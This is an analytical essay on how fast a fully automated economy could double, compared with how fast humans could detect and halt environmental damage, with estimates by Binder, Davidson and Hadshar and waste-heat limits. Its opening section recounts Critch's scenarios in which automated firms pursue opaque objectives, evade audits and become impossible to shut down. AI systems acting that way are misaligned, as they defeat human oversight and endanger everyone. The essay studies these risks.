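# Automated industrial growth and the speed of human detection and regulation

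## The scenario and the comparison of times it depends on

In a fully automated economy, machines do all the physical and mental work, including building more machines. No such economy exists, but the idea interests economists and AI researchers because human labour would no longer limit growth. A factory run by robots could make the parts for a second factory, the two could build two more, and so on for as long as materials and energy lasted. The rapid, compounding growth in physical production that might follow is called an industrial explosion.

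Such an economy would still occupy land, draw water, use energy and release waste, and each round of growth would increase all four. A planet is habitable while its temperature, air, water and land stay within the limits that people, and the ecosystems they depend on, can survive. Industrial growth that went on long enough would exceed those limits. Whether people could stop it first depends partly on politics and partly on timing, because the economy keeps growing while they work out what is wrong and decide what to do.

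### The production web

The best-known account of how this could go badly comes from Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. A familiar picture of AI catastrophe has a single system seizing control. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told several stories in which humanity dies out and nobody in particular, human or machine, is the cause. ("Multipolar" is jargon for a world with many powerful actors instead of one.)

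In the basic version, competing technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that use it outpace firms that don't, so nearly all firms adopt it. Automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading mostly with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything given raw materials, a site and electricity. Critch calls the resulting network, which needs no input from outside, the production web. It sells people large amounts of cheap goods. But its companies have no incentive to preserve resources that people need and machines don't, and arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen gradually run out.

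Critch gives several reasons why nobody steps in. Regulators struggle to work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, because the firms have switched to digital currencies and audits turn up no useful paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies still serve anyone. Lawyers can't make a case for harm, since the test in the story's competition law is whether consumers benefit, and consumers are doing very well. By the time people agree on what has happened, the web's facilities are too well defended, and too necessary for meeting basic needs, for anyone to switch them off.

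Critch then changed the details to show how little they matter. In one variant governments do respond, by demanding regular reports from the companies and their banks. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Some people ask officials to shut the web down, but officials find no way to do it short of civil war. Competitive pressure to produce drives every variant, and he claims it would lead to the same outcome whichever firms and governments played which part. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, in which the others keep going if one member is distracted.

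The fastest variant features self-running software organisations instead of companies, which broker deals for a cut of the profit. Many individuals never notice how much of the economy passes through these organisations. Some officials do notice and worry, but governments act slowly because the organisations, unlike a pandemic, are providing houses and food. In the second year the organisations begin covering the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory builds five more per day, so their number doubles every nine or ten hours. Industry has never grown nearly that fast, and Critch takes no position on how fast these events could really happen.

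*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, retells the story with more attention to its turning point. The web goes from helpful to harmful at a moment that the people in the story find hard to perceive. The change is so gradual that they can't organise against it, and eventually they can't reverse it. They are left to decide when and how to stop the web physically, and even the best outcome brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. Critch and Russell cite the fossil fuel industry as a real precedent, since people built it and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes the story as one of two scenarios in the appendix to a textbook chapter on AI risk.

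Owners and managers breathe the same air as everyone else, so a machine that served them faithfully should warn them that the oxygen was running out. Critch gives two reasons why this doesn't help in the stories. First, the companies' real objectives are encoded in opaque networks of parameters and may have little to do with what the owners want. Second, even if the warning arrives, no company can slow down alone without losing to competitors. Better-designed systems might fix the first problem, but they would do much less about the second, where people know about the damage and still fail to stop it.

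Critch's *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) puts a 50% chance on "industrial dehumanization", in which humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to AI and goes extinct through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He gave a further 35% chance to extinction from losing control of one of the first highly capable systems. He placed most of the 50% in the 2030s, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. These are one researcher's judgements, and he published no model to support them.

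His explanation for human inaction had also changed. He now called the process "effectively consensual" for a small fraction of humanity. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to willingly tolerate the replacement of the human economy and to gain power from it until they died as well. His evidence is that a surprising number of the hundreds of AI colleagues he has talked to seem comfortable with the idea. AI developers are not representative of humanity, but a minority that owned the factories might be enough for the process to go ahead. One reader who replied to Critch's 2024 post argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, but that they would lack agreement that it was coming and on which policies would prevent it. The reader thought AI could help them reach agreement on both faster, and that a gradual decline would leave plenty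 of time to use it.

### The opposite assumption

The disagreement is over that last point, about plenty of time. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, states the optimistic side most clearly, although he takes it as a starting point without defending it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks how separate harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and inequality, could feed one another until they amounted to a catastrophe. He assumes a "human-comprehensible pace of change", in which AI speeds up social and technological change and people suffer when they adapt badly, but change stays slow enough for them to engage with it, at least by using AI tools and building more agile institutions. He sets aside the possibility of radical change over weeks, days or hours.

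Bales doesn't keep the assumption throughout. He explains that it limits where his scenario starts but leaves open where it goes. In one of his endings, people struggle to find the source of their problems and coordinate a solution, partly because AI systems make decisions too quickly to follow. So his paper gives no evidence that people will keep up, but it does state what would have to be true for them to do so.

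Growth could also fall between his two cases. An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, though it would not transform the world in a week, and a person living in it might find each month comprehensible. Whether people could keep up depends on how long they need to notice and respond to changes.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. If it grows at a continuous rate r per year, its size after t years is its starting size multiplied by e^(rt), where e is about 2.718. The doubling time, d, is the time it takes to become twice as large:

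d = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

At 3% a year the doubling time is about 23 years, and at 7% it is about ten. The physicist Al Bartlett used the 7% case in his talk *Arithmetic, Population and Energy* because American electricity use had grown at about that rate for much of the industry's history. An economy that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 69%.

Bartlett also stressed that each doubling adds more than all the growth before it. His standard illustration, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, is a bottle of bacteria that divide once a minute. One bacterium goes in at 11:00, and the bottle is half full at 11:59 and full at noon. A table in NSTA's *Exponential Growth and Doubling Time*, written for science teachers, shows that at 11:54, six minutes before the bottle was full, the bacteria filled about 1.5% of it, so it would have looked almost empty.

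Steady exponential growth explains why the change in Critch and Russell's story is too gradual to provoke a response, yet resources run down at an alarming rate near the end. The percentage growth rate doesn't have to rise, and no machine has to turn hostile at the last moment.

### The test

Take some quantity that grows in step with the economy and would make the planet uninhabitable if it rose far enough, such as the heat that industry gives off. Call the catastrophic level H. Call the lowest level that monitoring can pick out from natural variation M. If the quantity doubles every d years, then t years after it passes M it stands at M × 2^(t/d). It reaches H when 2^(t/d) equals H/M. The time between the two levels, the response window, is therefore

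response window = d × log₂(H/M)

The logarithm is just the number of doublings that separate M from H. People act in time only if

detection time after M + response time < response window

Detection time here runs from the moment the change becomes detectable to a confirmed finding of what it is and what causes it. Response time runs from that finding to a measure that halts the growth. It continues if companies ignore a law or move their factories across a border in response.

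Suppose M is 1% of H. Then H/M is 100, so log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings remain. They take about 153 years at 3% annual growth and about 6.6 years at a one-year doubling time. The instruments, the catastrophic level and the warning are the same in both cases, but people have several generations to respond in the first and a little more than three two-year terms of the US Congress in the second.

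The window for other combinations, in years, is as follows.

| Doubling time | M is 10% of H | M is 1% of H | M is 0.1% of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 77 | 153 | 230 |
| 6 years | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Halving the doubling time halves the window, as each column shows. Sensitivity and errors in H matter much less. Making an instrument ten times more sensitive adds 3.3 doublings whatever the starting sensitivity, which is 77 years in a slow economy and a little over three in a fast one. If the planet could tolerate twice as much as scientists believed, people would gain only one doubling time.

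Suppose, for illustration, that people need 30 years to detect a problem and halt it. With 6.6 doublings available before catastrophe, they succeed if the economy takes about four and a half years or more to double. If the economy doubles every year, they would have to detect the change at about a billionth of the catastrophic level, since 2^30 is roughly a billion. Better thermometers or satellites will not make that possible for most kinds of environmental change.

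Passing the formula's test is necessary for a rescue but doesn't guarantee one, because the formula overstates people's chances in two ways. It treats the doubling time as fixed, but an automated economy might improve its own machines and double faster over time, which would shorten the window. It also assumes that halting growth is enough. That is nearly true of heat, which stops building up fairly soon after its source stops growing, but not of a pollutant that accumulates, because the total keeps rising even when yearly emissions hold steady.

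In Critch's stories, humans fail to respond in time for different reasons. In the fast story, the window is so short that hardly any human institution could respond within it. In the slower ones, there may be enough years, but competition between countries, dependence on cheap goods and a minority content with the outcome all lengthen the response time. Once nobody can shut the web down, the response time is infinite, so a longer window would not help.

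### Which numbers are measured

The inputs to the test differ considerably in quality. Detection and response times can be based on the recorded dates when scientists found past environmental problems and when governments halted some of them. M depends on existing instruments and natural background noise, both of which are measurable. H is a calculation that starts from physics and from what human bodies and crops can tolerate.

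The doubling time d is a forecast about an economy that does not exist, and it affects the answer more than anything else. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tentatively puts the initial doubling time for self-replicating robots at around a year. The last measured doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought calls the document a rough research note and warns that the estimate rests on many assumptions. In the example with M at 1% of H, the answer is 40 years using the measured doubling time and 6.6 years using the forecast.

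Past human response times come from a world whose economy grew by a few percent a year, and people in a fully automated economy might behave differently. Visible danger might make them respond faster, as might the AI tools and agile institutions that Bales has in mind, but rising living standards of the kind Critch describes might make them even slower. The test still shows how much improvement Bales's assumption requires. If people now need 30 years and the window is 6.6 years, their institutions have to become about four and a half times faster before the growth begins.

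## Estimating how fast an automated economy could double

Researchers estimate how fast an automated economy could double by calculating how long today's mines, factories and power stations would take to produce a second set of themselves if machines also did the work of the staff. Several estimates are close to one year. Critics mostly accept the arithmetic but argue that factors it leaves out would slow the economy down.

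### Why scarce labour holds growth back

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the amount of labour, A stands for technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1, often about a third. If the number of machines doubles and the number of workers stays the same, output rises by a factor of only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, because there are too few people to run the new machines. Doubling the machines again adds another 26%. But each doubling also doubles the cost of replacing machines that wear out, so eventually all investment goes on replacements and growth stops, unless technology improves or the population grows.

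If machines and workers both double, output doubles too. An economy can use its output to make more machines, but not more workers. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, identifies labour as probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving writes that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless because nobody would be free to staff them.

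If robots could build robots, factories could make their own labour. In the formula, L would become another kind of K, and output would be proportional to the stock of machines, including robot workers: Y = A × K. Growth would then depend on how much output goes into new machines and how quickly the old ones wear out, and it wouldn't slow down as the stock got bigger.

Binder defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. He argues that AGI could also run robots, because machines can already do skilled physical work under competent control. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery and built underwater structures by remote control. Today's AI is not yet AGI, and Binder says his own attempts to automate his job have failed. Every estimate of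 the doubling time assumes that AI reaches AGI.

### Binder's input-output calculation

Binder made his estimate in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), using input-output analysis. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s to study what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

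Binder started with the US government's tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and took from them what each industry uses up, such as how many dollars of steel, electricity and plastics go into each dollar of cars. He then added the buildings and equipment each industry needs to produce a dollar of output a year, and the share of that equipment it must replace every year because of wear. Finally, he set household consumption to zero, so that everything the economy makes goes into further production, and looked for the mix of industries that grows fastest.

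For example, suppose an economy has one industry, which needs a dollar's worth of machines to produce a dollar of output a year. Half of that output is used as materials, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. After 50 cents for materials and 10 cents for replacements, 40 cents of each dollar remain for new machines. The stock of machines therefore grows at 40% a year and doubles every 1.7 years (0.693 divided by 0.4).

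With 400 industries, the same accounting becomes

x = Ux + Wx + rCx

where x is the list of every industry's yearly output, U holds the materials that each industry uses up, W holds the replacements for worn-out equipment, and C holds the stock of equipment and buildings that each industry needs. The last term, rCx, is the new equipment that the economy must build to grow at rate r. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest r for which some mix of industries balances this equation, and economists call it the von Neumann growth rate. In that mix, all industries grow at the same rate, so none of them runs short of what the others supply.

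In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the present American economy. Construction rises from 5% to almost 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Shops, hospitals and restaurants contribute nothing to making more machines, so the growth rate doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors or babysitters.

The doubling time also depends on how many hours a week the factories run. With today's hours and free labour, Binder estimates that the economy would double in 1.1 years. If every plant ran day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, the time would fall to about ten months. If every plant ran all 168 hours of the week, it would fall to six months. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two cases. He then adjusted these figures for factors he had left out.

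| Binder's assumptions, each added to those above | Doubling time, emergency running | Doubling time, non-stop running |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computers have a cost | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost twice as much | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time to arrive | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| People consume some of the output | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

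Most of the doubling time goes into making ordinary machinery, metal and buildings. Robots add little to it, because they would be cheap compared with the work they do. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, about what it might cost at the production volumes of the car industry. Working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. The computers that control it would be cheaper still. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would take about 1.5 years to double at emergency running instead of 0.9, before the other deductions.

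Ore gets worse as miners use up the best deposits. Binder expects that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc will come to need two to three times as much equipment for each tonne of metal, and iron mines about 1.5 times as much. Worsening metal ores alone would lower a yearly growth rate of 0.79 by about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy.

Construction delays slow growth more. A factory that takes a year to build ties up steel and machines that could have been producing something else, and the faster the economy grows, the more output is lost during the wait. Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, the average delay is about half the building time, so his six months corresponds to a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory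 in 168 days. Even with an average delay of two years for buildings, the doubling time is about 1.4 years at emergency running, if nothing else slows growth.

Consumption has the largest effect. Binder used a standard rule in which a society grows at (r − ρ)/η, where r is the fastest possible rate, ρ measures how much less people value the future than the present, and η measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more. His results match ρ = 10% a year and η = 1.5. People would then consume a little under half of what the economy could otherwise reinvest, which nearly doubles the doubling time. He doubts that they would consume so much, because after two years a country that reinvested everything would be about twice the size of an initially equal rival that reinvested half.

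Fossil fuels are the weak point in the headline figures. Enough construction to make the economy four times larger would use up most of the world's remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder doubled the costs of mining and fossil fuels, which is supposed to cover the switch to cleaner power, and got a growth rate of 0.70, or a doubling time of 1.0 years. When he modelled that switch directly, at emergency running and before counting any delays, he got only 0.45 (1.5 years) for solar panels with four hours of batteries and 0.50 (1.4 years) for nuclear power. In his August article, he puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than to one. Applying his rule for consumption to the solar figure gives three years.

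### The slow start

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, which no country has. Binder therefore also modelled the change to that mix from the American economy of 2017. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. It grows slowly at first because power stations are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment, while the machine tools that could make that equipment are scarce. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Physical goods get more expensive at first because investors compete with everyone else for machinery and builders.

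So electricity would take about six years to quadruple, although the economy could later quadruple in about two. The four extra years matter a great deal to regulators, but they come at the beginning, when the economy is still close to its present size and the environmental change may be too small to notice.

### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, reaches a similar starting rate by two shorter methods. The first, which they give more weight, compares manufacturers' output with their physical capital. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce about $2.6 trillion of value (the note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). If all of that value were new physical capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then argue that the savings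 from running factories at night would outweigh the cost of robots and building delays, and that AI managers might make factories two to four times more productive. They therefore estimate a doubling time of roughly a year or less.

Unlike Binder's, this calculation leaves out wear and the equipment of the mines and power stations that supply the factories. It adds some support to his estimate but is not independent of it, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach.

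Their second estimate starts with a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of the best workers would be six times as productive, and so worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. They consider this too optimistic because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. Doubling the number of robots would also require new factories, which raises the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Cheap AI designers and managers would lower it to about one year.

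The two estimates rely on several guesses of a factor of two or more, and Davidson and Hadshar are not entirely consistent about the result. Their main text gives a doubling time of about a year, "rather than a month or a decade", while the appendix containing the calculations concludes with "a few years". They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. This suggests that doubling in two years is achievable without AI, though only for single products that drew on the rest of the economy.

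Robots may not be needed for the first burst of growth. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by directing human workers through phones with cameras and microphones. They guess that better instructions would double what each worker makes, better management would triple what firms make, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would increase physical output about tenfold. Each factor is speculative, but if the total is roughly right, the economy would double more than three times before any factory ran without people.

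### How growth could accelerate

Binder's first estimate holds technology fixed. In practice, companies usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before its cost halves. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between one and two and a half for computer hardware, and up to ten for some chemicals. Computer chips are an extreme case, at only 0.2 doublings. If robots and factories cost half as much to make, the same output produces twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before the growth rate doubled.

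This greatly affects the time available to respond. In the earlier example, 6.6 doublings remained once a harmful change became detectable. At a steady doubling time of one year, those doublings take 6.6 years. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, they take 5.8 years. If it doubles after every three, they take about 4.7 years, and if it doubles after every one, about two years.

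This acceleration must have a limit, which Davidson and Hadshar estimate from biology. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains and can respond to their surroundings, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. They therefore estimate that robots could double in days or weeks at the fastest. The comparison shows that complex things can physically copy themselves quickly, but rats don't have to make steel or computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that machinery with a less favourable learning curve could slow the growth of everything else.

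In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looked for faster growth in methods that people have already used. He removed the offices, vehicle cabs and payroll departments that exist only because firms employ people. He also assumed that factories would make cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, since a machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year. He then let each industry choose from American production methods dating back to 1947. A steel mill of that time needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery, which would be a worthwhile trade if robots did the work. Together, these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months if all output is reinvested, or roughly 7 to 14 months after allowing for consumption by the same rule as before.

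Construction lags prevent these methods from going much further. When a building takes as long to finish as the economy takes to double, making the factory inside more productive hardly helps. One reader, an engineer, replied to Binder that smaller machines could get around this limit, because many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size. He calculated a doubling time of about five weeks for a miniature machine shop, although ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way.

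The economist Robin Hanson estimated a doubling time of about a month by a different argument. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagined an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, which employers could copy as easily as software. By his account, the human economy doubled over hundreds of thousands of years when people were foragers, about every thousand years after they took up farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to weeks or months. Hanson's pattern contains only two jumps, so it's weak evidence about the size of a third. *The AI Industrial Explosion* also lists a 2001 paper in which Hanson used an economic growth model to estimate a doubling time of roughly a year.

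### Objections to fast growth

**Chips.** Robots need computer chips, and chip factories are slow and difficult to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that chip production probably has the longest delay of any process through which AI could speed up its own development. Binder replies that data centres would make up only 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing mix, so the economy could build far more chip capacity than it needed. When he raises the cost of robots and computing tenfold, the doubling time rises only to 1.5 years at emergency running.

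That test may be too lenient. Binder assumes that a computer performing 10^15 operations a second can match a human brain, but the estimate he relies on spans four orders of magnitude, and at the top of that range AI workers might need a hundred times as much computing. His tables also record what an industry buys on average, so they could miss a shortage of the specialised machines that print the most advanced chips. A chip shortage looks more likely to delay the first few doublings than to stop growth, because factories could make more of those machines too once they had learned how.

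Many economists expect a few tasks that machines can't do to hold back the rest of the economy, just as an assembly line is only as fast as its slowest stage. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper on these "weak links" by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. In their model, AI makes output just 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

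Binder answers that workers would move to the jobs that remained. If people still had to do one task in 20, those who used to do the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. That is a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the last tasks by then. He assumes that displaced accountants and drivers could do whatever machines couldn't, which is plausible for basic assembly but much less so for repairing chip-making equipment.

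Economists usually forecast gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything sold, whereas Binder forecasts how much industry physically makes. If people spent most of their money on services that only humans provide, GDP could grow slowly even while steel output doubled every year. The effects on the atmosphere and rivers would depend on the steel output, so the weak links that matter for habitability are those in the supply chain for machines.

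**Land and materials.** Metals have little effect, as the calculation of mining costs showed, and oil can be replaced, though growth would be slower. Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to run out before raw materials do. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots as efficient as people, about a billion times as many as companies have built. This overstates the room left for growth because it leaves out the energy used by the factories and mines where the robots would work. Still, growth could continue for many doublings before land or sunlight ended it, though the heat and carbon it produced would become dangerous sooner.

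The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that weak demand would limit growth, because production needs buyers and even the very rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. If machine owners spent all their income on more machines, output would soon exceed demand, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's unoccupied new cities.

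This is a good reason to doubt that people would choose the fastest possible growth for its own sake. But it is a weaker reason to expect slow growth, because much of the demand could come from governments and companies competing for power. Binder adds that consumer demand also has room to grow, since giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three more doublings. In Critch's stories, the companies trade mostly with one another, so weak demand from people wouldn't slow them down.

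**Energy for solar panels.** A reader of Forethought's note argued that an automated factory running on solar power couldn't double as quickly as the note's biological comparisons suggest, because the panels must first generate the energy used to make them. Binder treats this as a strict limit in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If a power system takes T years to pay back its energy, an economy running on it can't double in less than 0.693 × T years, even if everything else is free. He puts the payback time at 1.6 years with today's methods and solar power, which rules out doubling in less than about 1.1 years.

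However, most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. Binder calculated that thin plastic panels designed to last a year would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make them, along with batteries and 1,000 km of transmission lines. When he included the factories that make the panels and some delays, the shortest possible doubling time was between about ten days and a month. No company has deployed the type of solar cell in his design on a large scale, and robots and chips may take longer to reproduce than the power supply. The energy needed to build solar power therefore rules out a one-month doubling time with present-day technology, but not for an economy that has had years to redesign its equipment.

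### Economists' forecasts and the evidence for them

Most economists expect growth far slower than annual doubling. As an example, Binder cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's 2024 analysis, which he summarises as forecasting an increase of about 1% in American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that the analysis more or less assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Acemoglu also estimated the effect of AI that helps with some tasks, whereas Binder asks what would happen if machines did all of them. A low forecast for the next decade is therefore evidence about when full automation might arrive, or whether it will, but little evidence about how fast the economy would grow afterwards.

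Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at Epoch AI, gave the fullest review of the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They asked whether AI could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to around 30% a year. They gave three reasons it might: AI workers can multiply as the economy grows, their numbers could increase very quickly, and automating many jobs within a short time would itself raise output. They also examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and slow adoption.

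Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that most counterarguments to explosive growth were unlikely to be decisive, often because their proponents didn't calculate how much growth a bottleneck would allow. They considered explosive growth plausible but advised against high confidence, and named regulation and physical bottlenecks among the largest uncertainties. An economy growing 30% a year, a rate they call explosive, doubles in about 2.6 years, which is slower than most of Binder's estimates.

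The Foundation for American Innovation's critique of this review and an earlier report by Davidson points out that their models are extremely sensitive to α. Output grows as fast as the stock of machines when α is 1, but growth eventually fades when α is slightly below 1. The critique adds that finding new ideas takes more and more work, with American research productivity halving every 13 years on one estimate. The critique's writer expects AI to speed up growth considerably for a time, but struggles to imagine 30% a year lasting.

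Binder's calculation avoids the second problem because it assumes no new ideas, but it may not avoid the first. His equation in effect assumes α = 1, because every industry can double its output by doubling all its inputs. That is realistic for steel mills and machine shops as long as there is enough land, ore and room for their waste. The environmental damage that people would be trying to prevent may therefore be the strongest reason for growth to slow over the first ten doublings.

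After Binder's August article, a different concern came from the person who reposted an interview with him, Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. They praised Binder's work but wrote that it shows an industrial explosion is possible and shows very little about how likely one is. That seems right, because the von Neumann rate is a maximum that an economy reaches only if its owners choose to reinvest nearly everything. Regulation could also slow the build-out, although Binder expects a ban in one place to move it to another.

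### Slow, central and fast cases

The estimates support three cases. In the slow case, the economy doubles every three years. Binder's model gives this figure for factories that run the same hours as today while people consume a large share of output, and his solar-powered economy doubles at about the same rate with the same consumption. In the central case, the economy doubles every year, which is close to Davidson and Hadshar's estimates and within the range Binder's methods give when people consume some of the output. This case assumes either some improvement in production methods or an economy that reinvests most of what it makes.

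In the fast case, the economy doubles in one month. Hanson's estimate, the engineer's miniature machine shop and the limit on solar power all fall near that figure. This rate depends on technology that nobody has built, so an economy could reach it only after a period of slower growth. The table gives the response window for the same 6.6 doublings in all three cases. The calculation uses a constant doubling time and leaves out the slow start, which could add about four years in the central case if the window opened as soon as automation began.

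| Case | Doubling time | Continuous growth rate per year | Time for 6.6 doublings | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 years | 0.23 | 20 years | Today's production methods, high consumption, and either today's working hours or solar power |
| Central | 1 year | 0.69 | 6.6 years | Factories that run day and night, with better methods or high reinvestment |
| Fast | 1 month | 8.3 | 6.6 months | New technology, including small or short-lived machines and very cheap solar power |

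## Counting the doublings before the planet becomes uninhabitable

The figure of 6.6 doublings came from an example in which instruments could detect a harmful change at 1% of its catastrophic level. The actual number of doublings between today's economy and an uninhabitable planet depends on the kind of damage, and so mostly on the machines' energy source. Coal, oil and gas warm the planet by releasing carbon dioxide, nuclear power warms it only through the heat it gives off, and solar panels add less heat but take up land. For each kind of damage, the calculation counts how many times today's level must double to become dangerous, assuming energy use grows in step with output.

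### Waste heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) works out the consequences for an industrial civilisation on any Earth-like planet if its energy use keeps growing exponentially.

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, or about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Their other effects on the climate, mainly the warming from greenhouse gases minus the cooling from airborne particles, add about 2.7 watts per square metre. That is nearly 70 times as much, so climate scientists can usually ignore the waste heat from energy use. But after six more doublings of energy use, waste heat would about equal today's total from those other effects.

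Balbi and Lingam used an energy-balance model, in which a planet's temperature settles where the heat it sends into space equals the heat it receives. Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre of sunlight, according to Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*. Its surface averages about 288 kelvin (K), or 15 °C. A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero. A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, and in the simple model greenhouse gases always hold back the same fraction of that heat. If industry adds W watts per square metre, the new temperature T is therefore

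T = 288 × (1 + W/240)^(1/4)

and the waste heat needed to reach a given temperature is

W = 240 × [(T/288)^4 − 1]

Balbi and Lingam take 6 K of warming as the level at which biodiversity would collapse. Putting T = 294 K into the second equation gives about 20.6 watts per square metre. That is about 515 times today's waste heat, so energy use would have to double nine times to reach it (2^9 = 512).

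The second level is 42 K of warming, at which the planet would lose its water through a moist greenhouse. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) explains that water vapour then becomes abundant in the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits it and the hydrogen gradually escapes into space. With T = 330, the equation gives about 174 watts per square metre, or 12.1 doublings. Losing the oceans takes more than eight times as much heat as losing much of the planet's wildlife, but only three more doublings.

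With 3% annual growth, the two levels are about 210 and 280 years away. Under the previous estimates, they are 27 and 36 years away in the slow case, where the economy doubles every three years; 9 and 12 years away in the central case, where it doubles every year; and 9 and 12 months away in the fast case, where it doubles every month. These times leave out the slow start.

Accelerating growth brings both dates forward and closer together. Suppose the economy starts by doubling once a year and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Warming then reaches 6 K in about 5.3 years and 42 K in about 5.6. If the growth rate instead doubles after every doubling of the economy, warming reaches both levels after about two years, within days of each other. A society that waited for the first level before acting would then have no time to prevent the second.

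### Why the equation is too generous

The simple equation understates warming, as Balbi and Lingam acknowledge. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, estimated in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. That is about 0.76 °C per watt per square metre, while the simple equation gives only about 0.3. At the IPCC's rate, 6 K of warming takes about 8 watts per square metre, which energy use would reach after only 7.6 doublings.

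The equation is even less reliable for the loss of the oceans, because it implies that a hotter planet can always lose more heat. Goldblatt and Watson explain that heat loss has a limit, because a warming atmosphere eventually holds so much water vapour that little more heat can escape. If the planet absorbs more heat than this limit, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated, which is called a runaway greenhouse.

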